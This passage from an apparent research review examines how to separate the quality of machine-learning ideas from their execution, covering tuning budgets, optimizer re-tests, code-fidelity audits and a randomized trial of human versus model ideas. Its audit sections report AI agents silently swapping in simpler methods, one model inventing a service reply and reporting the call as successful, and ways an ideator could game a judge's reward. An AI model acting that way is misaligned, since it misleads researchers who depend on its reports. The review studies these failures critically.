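A leads for up to ten trials and B leads from the eleventh. Two honest teams with different budgets would publish opposite conclusions.

Dodge and colleagues found a real case much like this one. They ran 50 random trials each of a neural network and logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on judging the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than ten trials, and the neural network did with more. They also tested an earlier paper's conclusion that keeping a pre-trained language model's weights fixed works better than training them further. That held for budgets between about six hours and one day, but further training was better with a budget of ten days.

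Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low, because the formula treats the n trials as draws with replacement and can count the same trial twice. If a team runs two trials that score 70 and 85, the best of two is 85, but the formula gives 81.25. Averaging the best score over every set of n different trials removes the bias. The correction matters most when n is close to the number of trials run, which is where researchers usually quote their results.

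The curve also connects the two definitions of quality. Each point is a form of executor-relative quality for an executor who uses one program and tries n random settings. As n grows, the curve rises towards the program's best result within the range searched. A bug or a badly chosen range lowers the whole curve.

### How much faster is Muon?

Optimizers for language models are now the most thoroughly re-tested group of methods. Wen and colleagues, whose finding about the undertuned AdamW baseline was discussed earlier, tuned eleven optimizers. They started near the settings chosen by each optimizer's inventors and varied one setting at a time, keeping a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the settings until no change met that threshold. They did this for six combinations of model size and data, then re-tuned only the sensitive settings for six larger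 combinations. For the largest models, with 1.2 billion weights, they predicted good settings from the smaller runs.

Speedup here is the amount of data AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needs. Papers had claimed a speedup of 2 for Muon, Mars and Sophia, and 1.4 for Soap. After equal tuning, no optimizer exceeded 1.4. At 1.2 billion weights, the speedup for Muon and Soap fell to about 1.1, and Muon's average score on ten standard tests was no better than AdamW's (67.0% against 67.2%).

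Two details support their view that poor baselines caused most of the inflated claims. Soap's inventors were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately, and their claim came closest to the re-measured value. Sophia's inventors had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their comparison was still misleading because their code was faulty. It did not fully shuffle the training data, and AdamW worked best in it with an unusually low learning rate. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage over AdamW on models with fewer than half a billion weights.

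Equally tuned comparisons can still disagree. Semenov and colleagues ran a similar benchmark in 2025 and ranked Mars above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse and attributed the difference mainly to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned runs used at most 0.1 million tokens (word fragments) per batch, and Wen's used at least 0.4 million. Each team chose a size that suited its hardware. Both may be right under their own conditions, in which case the disagreement is an interaction between idea and executor.

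Researchers disagree about whether Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady speedup of about 1.4 times for Muon, Soap and a related optimizer from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. The speedup is steady only if the learning rate and weight decay follow particular rules as the model grows. Halving or doubling either value on the larger models gave equal or worse results, which suggests the rules came close to the best settings.

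*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a follow-up to Wen's benchmark, confirms a speedup of about 10% for Muon with ordinary weight decay at 1.2 billion weights. A variant that fixes the size of the weight matrices instead was 20–30% faster than AdamW, and its lead grew with longer training. This result favors Muon only if the variant counts as the same idea. The follow-up also reports a lower loss than AdamW's at 8 billion weights, but the researchers chose both optimizers' settings by hand, so it is not a test with equal tuning.

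*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) advises against averaging such results into one percentage, because a speedup depends on whether the researcher counts tokens, steps, arithmetic or seconds, on the target loss, and on how well the baseline was tuned. The direction of the effect is the same in most of these studies. Optimizers that treat weights as matrices, such as Muon and Soap, beat AdamW in all three comparisons above that report speedups. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) cites another comparison in which they also won when training diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that Muon beats a tuned AdamW, but not of how large the gain is.

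Untuned baselines still appear in recent papers. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) compares a new optimizer with Adam at one fixed learning rate and no weight decay on every task. The paper's stated reason is that the test is about situations where extensive tuning is impractical. This is a sensible test of performance without tuning, but it provides little evidence about whether the new optimizer would beat a tuned Adam.

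### Unnamed code changes in reinforcement learning

Equal tuning doesn't help if the programs being compared differ in ways that their papers barely mention. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) examined such a case in reinforcement learning, where a model tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Large updates can ruin the model's behaviour, so the TRPO algorithm limits how much each update may change it. Its successor, PPO, replaces the explicit limit with clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%. PPO scored higher, and researchers generally credited clipping.

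Engstrom and colleagues found nine other changes in PPO's standard code that the PPO paper mentioned only in passing or not at all. For example, the code rescaled rewards and started the network from a special pattern of weights. None of these changes is specific to PPO, so the team built a version of PPO without them and a version of TRPO with them. They tuned these and the two standard versions by grid search, and trained at least 80 models for each result. The table, calculated from their average rewards, shows PPO's lead over TRPO on three simulated walking and hopping tasks.

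| Task | Standard PPO against standard TRPO | Both with the extra changes | Both without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | +501 | +242 | −56 |
| Hopper | +470 | +47 | +99 |
| Humanoid | +220 | −224 | +88 |

The first column shows the kind of comparison found in the original papers. When both algorithms have the same extra changes, PPO's lead halves on the first task, nearly vanishes on the second and reverses on the third. No single number would correctly describe the effect of PPO on Humanoid, because PPO is better without the changes and TRPO is better with them, and both differences are well outside the margins of error.

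This is the crossed design from the previous section, applied to parts of a program instead of executors. It works because the researchers could list the parts and switch them on and off. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the search for TRPO's best version also covered which extra changes to use, while PPO kept its standard set. Some of TRPO's advantage on Humanoid may come from that tuning.

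Engstrom and colleagues also checked the mechanism, as Suchman recommended for social programmes. Clipping should keep the change in each action's probability within a set proportion, but the largest changes they measured while training PPO regularly exceeded that limit, with or without the extra code changes. A version with the extra code changes but no clipping did better than one with clipping alone on all three tasks, though the margin on Walker2d was small. Together with the table, these results are strong evidence that researchers had credited the wrong part of the program.

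The same problem has recurred with language models. Many developers now train them with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each answer against other answers to the same question, or with a later variant called DAPO. According to *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), these algorithms also differ in how they average the loss. PPO and DAPO average over tokens, while GRPO averages over whole answers, and DAPO produces longer answers than GRPO. A comparison of GRPO and DAPO as released is therefore also a comparison of two ways of averaging the loss.

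Differences between methods have often been small when researchers held more of the set-up equal. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), PPO reached a reward of 0.567 and GRPO 0.575 after 250 steps, though this comparison covers only one small model on one arithmetic puzzle task. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) revisits a published claim that training only to make wrong answers less likely works better than standard GRPO. On science questions, accuracy was comparable whether training used only wrong answers, only right answers or both, which is roughly what theory predicts for large batches. But the original claim was about mathematics, so the new result may limit it without refuting it.

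### Re-scoring reasoning models

In some comparisons, the evaluation differs more than the training does. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-scored published models trained to solve mathematics problems step by step. They used the same software and hardware for every model, chose the best answer-generation settings for each one, and repeated the smaller tests ten times with different random seeds. They did not retrain the models, so the seeds affected only how the finished models generated answers.

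The 2024 AIME mathematics exam, a popular test, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The standard deviation of scores across random seeds was 5 to 15 points, depending on the model and the test. Changing only the computer cluster moved one model's score by up to 8 points.

Many of the models started from R1-Distill, a small DeepSeek model that scored 28.7% on this exam. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10–15% from further reinforcement learning on several tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-scored the three Open-RS models, they got 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, and found no statistically significant improvement. Of the models trained from R1-Distill, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across tests. It scored 37.0% on this exam and 30.3% on the 2025 one, where R1-Distill scored 22.3%.

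They may be slightly too severe. They point out that recent gains fall within the range of R1-Distill's individual runs, but an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. Another model, STILL-3, beat R1-Distill by 6.0 points on the 2024 exam, or about 2.6 standard errors if the only source of error is chance in generating answers. Its lead on the 2025 exam was only 1.7 points, well within that error. The gain may be real for one set of 30 questions but not extend to new ones.

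Many reported gains over one strong starting model were mostly noise, but reinforcement learning did help models that had not already learned from a stronger model's worked solutions. One such model, with 7 billion weights, rose from 64.3% to 79.4% on a larger test of 500 problems.

Re-scoring released models removes measurement errors, but it separates idea from execution less than any other design in this section, because each model combines an algorithm, a set of training problems, a computing budget and a developer's skill. DeepScaleR's success could come from any of these.

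### Moving ideas into another codebase

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 proposed changes to the Transformer, the network behind almost all current language models. They programmed every change in the same Google codebase and kept the settings fixed, except that they switched optimizers for two changes that trained badly with the standard one. The original papers had generally reported improvements, but in the new codebase most changes made no meaningful difference or made the model worse.

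The changes that helped were mostly of three kinds. Some were small, such as a different activation function (the simple formula a network applies between layers). Others used more weights or computation. The rest had been developed in the same codebase. Narang and colleagues suspect that many improvements depend on details of the surrounding code and don't carry over.

The third group has another possible explanation. Several of the study's authors had invented methods in it, and inventors probably implement their own ideas especially well. The study's design can't separate the effect of a codebase that suits an idea from the effect of a programmer who understands the idea.

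Narang and colleagues considered whether they had programmed the other changes badly. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied said it was correct. Their replies are useful evidence that the code matched the original techniques, but they cover only a minority of the changes.

They also tested whether fixed settings explained the poor results, using the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its loss was 2.40, against 2.18 for the ordinary Transformer. They tried 25 other configurations, of which only two improved on 2.40, and the best reached 2.27. Tuning therefore closed more than half of the gap. But 25 trials of one method are weak evidence about 40 methods, and the search for the LSTM's best settings had taken far more trials.

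The question is still open for newer changes. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 more recent configurations with a baseline at 1.2 billion weights, again with one shared set of training settings. The models were scored on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and three baseline runs with different seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Six changes appeared to help, but only two remained after correcting for the 19 comparisons, with gains of 0.9 and 0.7 points. One of these two failed to train at 3 billion weights with any of three seeds.

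Even the surviving change, a modified attention formula called Softpick, is uncertain. Its significance depends on a standard deviation estimated from only three baseline runs. A direct test of three Softpick runs against those three gives p = 0.0053, above the 0.0026 threshold for 19 comparisons. However, all seven promising changes that completed training at 3 billion weights beat the baseline there, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They shared a single baseline run, so an unlucky seed in that run could have made all seven look better. The results are consistent with several of these changes helping a little and the study being too small to identify which.

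Shared code can also make an implementation less faithful. One of the 19, HyperConnections, carries information between layers along several parallel channels. Zhao and colleagues left out the part that mixes these channels at each layer's input, because their common code had no place for it. Their version lost 2.0 points at the smaller size and failed to train at the larger one. The original favourable result used the full method in a much larger model, so these poor results are weak evidence against HyperConnections.

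Both teams deliberately used fixed settings. Narang and colleagues argue that a truly useful change should work without special tuning. They add that if the settings were the problem, they should have happened to suit at least a few of the methods. Zhao and colleagues say that tuning each method would bring back the confound they wanted to remove.

These arguments have some force, but fixed settings favor the baseline. Researchers arrived at the standard settings by tuning ordinary Transformers, so the baseline starts near its best, while how well those settings suit a new method is a matter of chance. Wen and colleagues found that moving one setting away from its best value is often enough to change which optimizer wins. Zhao and colleagues accept that their design disadvantages any method whose inventors recommend other settings. A shared-settings study measures how well a change works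 as a drop-in replacement. That is useful to know, but the change may perform far better with its own tuning.

The compute required explains part of the choice. One of Zhao's smaller runs occupied eight processors for 16 hours. Giving each of the 19 configurations 25 trials of that size would have taken about 61,000 processor-hours.

### Why equal budgets can be unfair

Giving every method the same number of trials favours methods with few settings, even though it seems fairer than giving them all the same settings. Suppose each setting has a good range that covers a third of the values searched, and a method works only when all its settings are good. A random trial succeeds one time in 9 for a method with two settings and one time in 243 for a method with five. With 50 trials each, the chance of at least one success is 99.7% for the method with two settings and 19% for the method with five.

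Lucic and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and call it fair, because practitioners face the same difficulty when they search for good settings. This defence holds for executor-relative quality but not for best-case quality, which should not depend on how hard a method's good settings are to find.

The width of the search matters as well as the number of settings. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced the AlgoPerf contest for optimizers, NadamW did better than AdamW when the search included the setting β₁, and about the same when β₁ stayed at its default. Two older optimizers did poorly partly because their good settings varied widely between tasks, so the organisers had to search wide ranges that contained mostly bad settings.

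Giving every method identical ranges doesn't solve this. Choi and colleagues point out that settings with the same name can have different units or best values in different optimizers. They chose a separate range for each optimizer after preliminary trials, and they admit that the effort behind such a choice is hard to measure because it draws on years of experience across the field. Even in an "equal" comparison, an established method therefore has a great deal of earlier tuning built into its ranges and defaults. This can bias the comparison against the new idea, the opposite of the bias in the paper that proposed it.

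AlgoPerf also has a track in which entrants must submit one group of settings for all nine training tasks, with no tuning for individual tasks. This rewards methods that are easy to use and penalises a method that would win on most tasks after a little adjustment. Fixed settings, equal trials and unlimited tuning can each produce a different winner, and the expected-best-score curve shows the number of trials at which the winner changes.

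These studies show that a published gain is a biased label for the quality of an idea, usually in favour of the authors' own method. A model trained in research judgment by predicting published results would learn this bias too. We cannot tell from these studies how large the bias is across machine learning as a whole, because researchers probably re-test claims that are prominent or that they already doubt.

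Re-run comparisons provide better labels, but each study covers at most a few dozen methods, and some cover only two or three. Pooled, they might be enough to check a trained judge, but they are too few to train one. For new ideas, a laboratory could run n trials each of the idea and the baseline and use the difference in their expected best scores as the reward. This would stop an ideator from gaining reward through comparison with an untuned baseline. Ideas that are easy to tune would still get more reward, and if each idea is implemented only once, a bug would still count against the idea. At the scale of Zhao's smaller models, 25 trials of one idea would take 3,200 processor-hours, so this reward is practical only for much smaller experiments.

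## Audits of whether the code carries out the idea

An audit compares a program with the written idea it is meant to carry out. It can find that the code crashes, that it runs but does something else, or that the specification is too vague for anyone to say what faithful code would be.

A crash is the easiest fault to handle because the team can see it and ask for new code. A careful reader can, in principle, spot a vague specification before anyone writes code. Code that runs but doesn't implement the idea does the most harm to an outcome reward, because it returns a plausible score that gets credited to the wrong idea.

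In an invented example, the baseline scores 0.48 and an executor receives two difficult ideas, one that would score 0.60 and one that would score 0.40. It can't get either to work, so it programs a standard method that scores 0.52 and doesn't report the switch. Both ideas get a score of 0.52, which extra seeds would only confirm, and training that favours anything above the baseline makes both more likely. If both programs had crashed, the good idea would have lost out unfairly, but the bad one would have gained nothing.

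### Code that drifts from the plan

AI agents make substitutions like this. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning idea to a finished paper with little human help. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and reviewed the work, and Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper for Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

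All three failures involved what Trehan and Chopra call implementation drift, in which the agent meets a technical obstacle and switches to a simpler, more familiar method, while the code still resembles the planned research. One idea was to train a learned simulator of an environment together with a planner that searches a tree of possible actions. The run hit its time limits after 1% of the training steps. Instead of fixing the cause, the agent rewrote the training script around actor-critic, a simpler and more common method. Any score from that script would have been recorded as a result for tree search. A reviewer of the successful paper noted that even its version of the method under test differed from the standard one.

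Four attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the coding models (Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4) are now old, but newer models still make such substitutions. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce figures from published papers. One figure tested whether an agent could learn skills by exploring and then use them on new tasks. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 supplied a ready-made library of skills, including ones that solved the new tasks. For another figure, comparing performance at low and high temperatures, GPT-5.5 drew both sets of data from a function that had no temperature setting. These cases don't show how often substitution happens, because the researchers looked for them where their own agent had won by the widest margins.

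*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) describes agents that note a flaw in a method, typically in a code comment, and then use the method anyway because it is easier. In one case, a Qwen model without the access key for an outside service invented the service's reply and wrote its report as if the call had worked.

Repeating the attempt may not expose a fault in the implementation. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports five runs per task on 50 ordinary software tasks. On 19 of them, GPT-5 submitted a wrong patch in all five runs. Llama 4 did so on 33 tasks and Gemini on 4. These failures clustered on tasks that are easy to misread, eight of which no model solved. A crossed design can't detect this kind of shared error.

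Human researchers' code also departs from their papers. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 confirmed mismatches between papers and their public code in *SciCoQA*, using discussion threads and reproduction reports. In one, the paper describes adjusting a network layer with two learned quantities, but the code first squeezes both into the range from 0 to 1. Just over half of the mismatches were like this one, where the code does a step differently from the paper. The rest were steps in the paper that the code lacked, or important components in the code that the paper didn't mention, like the extra changes in PPO.

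### Ideas too vague to implement

*IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; not the group that built SAGE) is the most detailed study of vague specifications. It calls a specification "codification-ready" if a competent programmer could build a faithful first version without unsupported assumptions about the core method. A specification isn't ready if two competent programmers could make materially different choices that define the method, and there is no evidence of which the author intended. Routine details such as seeds, hardware and conventional batch sizes may stay open.

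The benchmark contains 660 specifications, each with one labelled gap. Ma and colleagues looked for real gaps in discussion threads about research code and in reports by people who had tried to reproduce papers. Language models picked out places where someone had got stuck on a missing or unclear detail and later found the answer. One person screened every candidate, and a second checked those the first had kept or was unsure about. They kept a gap only if the sources supported a definite answer, which left 163. They made the other 497 gaps by removing or altering one decisive detail in a complete specification.

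The gaps are classed as ambiguity, missing information or contradiction, and divided further into ten categories, such as a missing evaluation procedure. In one real example, the specification describes how a network weighs neighbouring points in a graph but omits a step that shrinks negative scores. GPT-5.6-Sol, the best of the 13 models tested, classified this specification as ready.

Models are given three tasks: judging whether a specification is ready, finding the gap in one that isn't, and, once told the gap, proposing a question or a search that would fill it. The table compares GPT-5.6-Sol with machine-learning researchers, who worked on a sample of 100 cases. Scores are out of 100.

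| Task | Model, real gaps | Researchers, real gaps | Model, artificial gaps | Researchers, artificial gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge readiness | 67.5 | 91 | 86.4 | 95 |
| Find the gap | 9.6 | 52 | 12.2 | 65 |
| Ask for what is missing | 80.6 | 90 | 96.2 | 97 |

On real cases, the model accepted 31% of the specifications that had a gap and rejected 34% of those that were ready. Its score of 9.6 for finding the gap understates its ability, because an answer counts only if it also assigns the right type and category. On a sample of 50 real cases, the model scored 10% by that rule and 40% when human judges asked only whether it had found the right gap. The researchers' score of 52 is also low. Even experts often can't tell from a specification alone which missing detail will matter.

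A smaller experiment by Ma and colleagues connects gaps in the text to faults in the code. They had GPT-5.6-Sol write programs for 20 specifications, each missing a decisive detail. Fourteen programs ran and nine passed every test, but only six made the same choice as the original research code where the detail was missing. At least three programs therefore passed every test while implementing a different method. When the model also received the missing detail, 19 programs ran, 17 passed every test and 18 made the original choice. Because the specifications were chosen for their gaps, the 30% fidelity rate (six of 20) is weak evidence of how often agents depart from a complete specification.

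### How often agents get research code right

Benchmarks of research code differ in how much they leave for the agent to write. *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes functions from the code of 23 papers on language models and gives agents 28 tasks that involve rewriting them. Unit tests check each answer, and a model judge then classifies it as wrong in its logic, right in its logic but wrongly programmed, or fully correct. This usefully separates misunderstanding a method from making a coding mistake. But the models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, are long out of date, and filling in a missing function in a working program leaves the agent far fewer choices than implementing a new idea. AutoExperiment, a similar benchmark, varies the difficulty by removing up to five functions.

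*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers when the original authors had released code, data and trained weights, and on 27% when it had to train the model itself. When there was no code and agents had to implement the method from the paper, the best success rate was 15%. Of all 400 attempts, 73 succeeded.

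These rates probably understate what current AI can do, since the four models tested (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2) don't include the strongest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The three groups also contain different papers, so the missing code may not explain all of the drop from 41% to 15%. Humans don't always succeed either. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code.

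Reaching a published number is also only indirect evidence that the code carries out the idea. A program can reach the number without implementing the method faithfully, or miss it despite being faithful because the original result was lucky. The agents in this test had the paper's results to check against, but their most common error, in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write the method without checking any part of it against those results.

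### How reliable the judges are

Nobody can read every program in a training run that tests thousands of ideas, so a model has to do most of the auditing. The best models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested found only 46.7% of the 92 real mismatches between papers and their code. But when the researchers checked 20 papers, they confirmed 94% of the additional mismatches that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reported.

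A warning from such an auditor therefore deserves attention, but a clean report is weak evidence that the code is faithful. Suppose 30% of programs depart from their specification, and the auditor catches 46.7% of those and never raises a false alarm. About 19% of the programs it passes are still unfaithful. The models were worst at detecting components that the paper never mentioned, because any program contains many legitimate details that a paper leaves out. Most also did worst on the newest papers, which suggests that they had partly memorized the older ones and would do even worse on new ideas. *Dude* (2026) presents a later system for the same task that uses several agents to search from both the paper and the code.

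How well judges agree with people seems to depend on the question.

| Question | Model and people agree | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent reproduce the result? (Salunkhe and colleagues) | F1 of 0.82 | Unknown, with one grader per run |
| Is this real specification ready? (Ma and colleagues) | 67.5% of cases | 92% of cases |
| Which of two replications is better? (Falck and colleagues) | About 60% of pairs | About 65% of pairs |

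F1 combines the share of a judge's passes that are right with the share of true successes it passes. If those two shares are equal, an F1 of 0.82 means people would have failed about 18% of the runs the judge passed. The last row converts the published rank correlations, 0.19 between judge and people and 0.30 between people, into shares of pairs. Those correlations come from ten tasks chosen because two model judges disagreed about them, so agreement on ordinary tasks is probably higher. People agreed much more on a narrow question with written rules than on overall quality, which is a reason to build audits from narrow questions.

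Falck and colleagues used their judge's scores as the reward for training Faraday, a fairly small model that directs GPT-5.5 as its programmer, on 242 tasks of reproducing a hidden figure. For each task, a model writes a marking scheme with five parts: how closely the figure matches, how well the result supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment implements what the paper describes (implementation fidelity), how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it acted honestly. GPT-5.5 then has ten minutes to examine the code and the record of the run, and it can re-run the program. It scores each part from 0 to 1, and the reward is the average of the five scores. During training, the researchers averaged three separate judgments and kept the marking scheme hidden from Faraday.

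An average score can be gamed. A run with no fidelity and full marks elsewhere would earn 0.8, although a judge that noticed the fault would probably lower the other scores too. Salunkhe and colleagues address this by setting the whole score to zero for serious violations, such as copying a number from the paper. After training, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of tasks from new fields. Its advantage came from more thorough experiments, better support for the claim and closer figures, while its fidelity was about the same as Claude's.

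It is unclear whether Faraday learned to score well with the judge in ways that people would reject. Falck and colleagues argue that a judge that reviews the whole run afterwards is harder to game than a fixed test. Experts ranked Faraday above both rivals in 29 of 41 comparisons, but these covered only runs where the judge had already given Faraday a clear lead. When the judge ranked the same runs twice, the two rankings agreed on about 83% of pairs, more often than the judge agreed with people. Averaging three judgments doesn't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time. The same model wrote much of the code and judged it, so it may have missed its own misreadings. A better test would have people rate fidelity on randomly chosen runs from early and late in training.

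The ideator could also game a fidelity score by proposing vague ideas, which are easy to follow because they rule out so little, or by restating standard methods, which are easy to program correctly. A reward for fidelity would favour both unless a separate check rejected them. With current models, the check for vagueness would pass about a third of the specifications it should reject.

### Where the idea ends and the executor's work begins

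In the experiment with 20 programs, the standard for fidelity was the original research code. Many of the programs that fell short had filled a gap in the specification with a plausible choice that differed from the original code, without necessarily contradicting anything written. Whether they carried out the idea depends on whether "the idea" means the written specification or what the author had in mind.

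Suppose a specification has two reasonable readings, one that gains 1.0 point and one that gains nothing. One executor picks the better reading 70% of the time and another picks it 30% of the time. The specification's executor-relative quality is then 0.7 with the first executor and 0.3 with the second. If the author adds a sentence specifying the better reading, both executors reach 1.0. Without that sentence, the choice of reading is the executor's contribution, and it determines the whole result.

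No experiment can determine which choices belong to the idea, so researchers decide by convention, and their conventions differ. Ma and colleagues leave out conventional optimizer settings unless they are central to the contribution. Baumgärtner and Gurevych leave out bugs, as well as default settings that a user can change to match the paper. The instructions for one baseline in *Dude* include mismatches in formulas, logic or "other settings". These conventions can exclude choices that decide the outcome. For example, Lion and AdamW need very different weight decay, so a specification could count as ready even though its score depended on a setting it omitted.

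Auditors can check code against the author's intention when the research is published, because someone can answer questions or the original code exists. A new idea from an AI model may consist only of its wording. If the team asks the model to clarify the idea, it may answer differently each time, and each answer creates a new, narrower idea.

A team that trains an ideator should therefore decide what counts as the idea before it sees any scores. Otherwise it will be tempted to credit successes to the idea and blame failures on the executor. One workable rule is that the idea includes everything written down before the executor starts, including answers to the executor's questions. The executor then records every later choice that could change the method. Under this rule, an ideator that leaves a decisive choice open is scored on the average result of the executor's choices. Being more specific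 helps the ideator only when it chooses better than the executor would have.

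## A randomised trial in which people carried out assigned ideas

An audit can show whether a program carries out an idea, but not how the idea would have performed with a different programmer. Randomly assigning ideas to programmers is one way to stop differences in their skill from favouring some ideas over others. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this with 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying out an idea written by either another researcher or a language model.

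The ideas came from an earlier experiment by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). In it, 49 researchers each wrote one proposal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 rough ideas on each of seven topics, but only about 200 per topic were distinct. The team took 49 of the model's ideas from the top of an automatic ranking, and a team member picked another set of 49 by hand. All the ideas were about prompting, which means changing the instructions given to a language model without training it. Every proposal followed the same template, including a step-by-step experiment plan, and a model rewrote them all in one style to hide who had written them. Then 79 reviewers scored the proposals before anyone had tried them out, and these are the "before" scores in the trial.

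### How the trial protected the comparison

Each executor first named the topics they wanted to work on, and the team then drew an idea at random from those topics. This kept the work within people's expertise but stopped the most skilled executors from picking the most promising ideas. Neither the executors nor the reviewers knew whether an idea came from a person or a model. Executors completed 19 projects based on human ideas and 24 based on a model's ideas.

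The executors could not change the core method. They could change experimental details if they logged each change, and the team checked the logs. One executor found an idea so vague that they would have had to invent the method, so the team ended that project. The remaining projects averaged 2.9 changes for human ideas and 3.1 for the model's. These changes included using newer language models or stronger baselines and filling in missing settings.

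The totals are similar, but the kinds of changes differed. The 24 model ideas needed 18 changes of dataset and 13 changes to how the experiment measured success, while the 19 human ideas needed 11 and 5. One of the model's plans relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. People carrying out human ideas more often had to fill in the wording of prompts.

Each executor handed in their code and a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project, and also rated how well the project followed the original proposal. Faithfulness averaged 6.48 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.42 for model ideas, and code quality averaged 3.58 out of 5 for both. These ratings make it unlikely that one group of executors did much sloppier work than the other, but they are less reassuring about any single project. On the review form, a 6 for faithfulness means that the core idea is intact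 but the implementation has some notable changes. The code rating is based on whether the code is complete, well organised and easy to re-run, so a tidy program with a silent bug could score well.

### What happened to the scores

Reviewers used four of the same measures before and after execution, each on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after | Change |
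|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The model's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution. Their scores then fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, and they ended up lower on all four.

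Whether the final deficit of the model's ideas is statistically significant depends on what counts as one data point. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, human ideas have a significant lead on excitement, effectiveness and overall score. But the four or five reviews of a project all judge the same idea and the same executor's work, so they are not independent evidence about whether human ideas are better than the model's. With one average score per idea, none of the differences is significant. On effectiveness, the published p-value implies a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the results are compatible with anything from a deficit of 1.7 points for the model's ideas to a lead of 0.4.

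### Where the gap came from

On effectiveness, the difference between the two drops is 1.83 points, which is the sum of the model's lead before execution (1.17) and its deficit afterwards (0.66). The earlier lead makes up almost two-thirds of this difference, and over four-fifths of the difference on novelty. The significant result therefore mostly reflects the first reviewers' preference for the model's proposals, which did not persist once there were results to judge, rather than damage done by execution.

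Si and colleagues examined the reviewers' comments to find out why. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea called "Adaptive Confidence-Guided Prompting" would be worth publishing if the experiments showed significant improvements. After execution, reviewers could see the results and also noticed missing baselines, high running costs and poorly chosen metrics. One gave "Empathetic Cascading Networks" a low overall score because it did little better than prompting the model to be empathetic.

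The executors' changes explain some of the drop, but probably not much. Six of the model's proposals included studies with human judges, which the executors replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. In one case a reviewer had praised the planned study with native speakers, and a later reviewer criticised its absence. The executors made no such replacement in the human ideas. When Si and colleagues left out those six projects, the scores for the model's ideas still fell by 1.11 to 2.01 points. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) presents the trial's argument as a process of elimination, in which the executors' changes cannot account for the gap, so it must come from the ideas themselves and from the way people first judged them.

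Chance may also have inflated the model's early lead. The 24 model ideas in the trial had averaged 6.00 on expected effectiveness, while the two full sets of 49 had averaged 5.48 and 5.57. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.83, against 5.10 for all 49. If the executed ideas happened to get generous or harsh reviewers the first time, a second set of reviewers would have moved the scores back towards those averages even without any experiments. Measured from the full-set averages, the model's ideas lose about 1.4 points on effectiveness and the human ideas lose 0.3, which shrinks the gap between the drops from 1.8 points to about 1.1. On the other three measures, the same calculation leaves a gap of between 0.7 and 1.5 points, so the effect is probably real but smaller than reported. A third group of reviewers, scoring the unexecuted proposals again, would have measured the role of chance directly.

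### Could the first scores predict the results?

Within each group, an idea's score before execution poorly predicted its score afterwards. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship.

| Measure | Correlation, human ideas | Correlation, model ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 0.21 | −0.32 |
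| Effectiveness | 0.02 | 0.17 |
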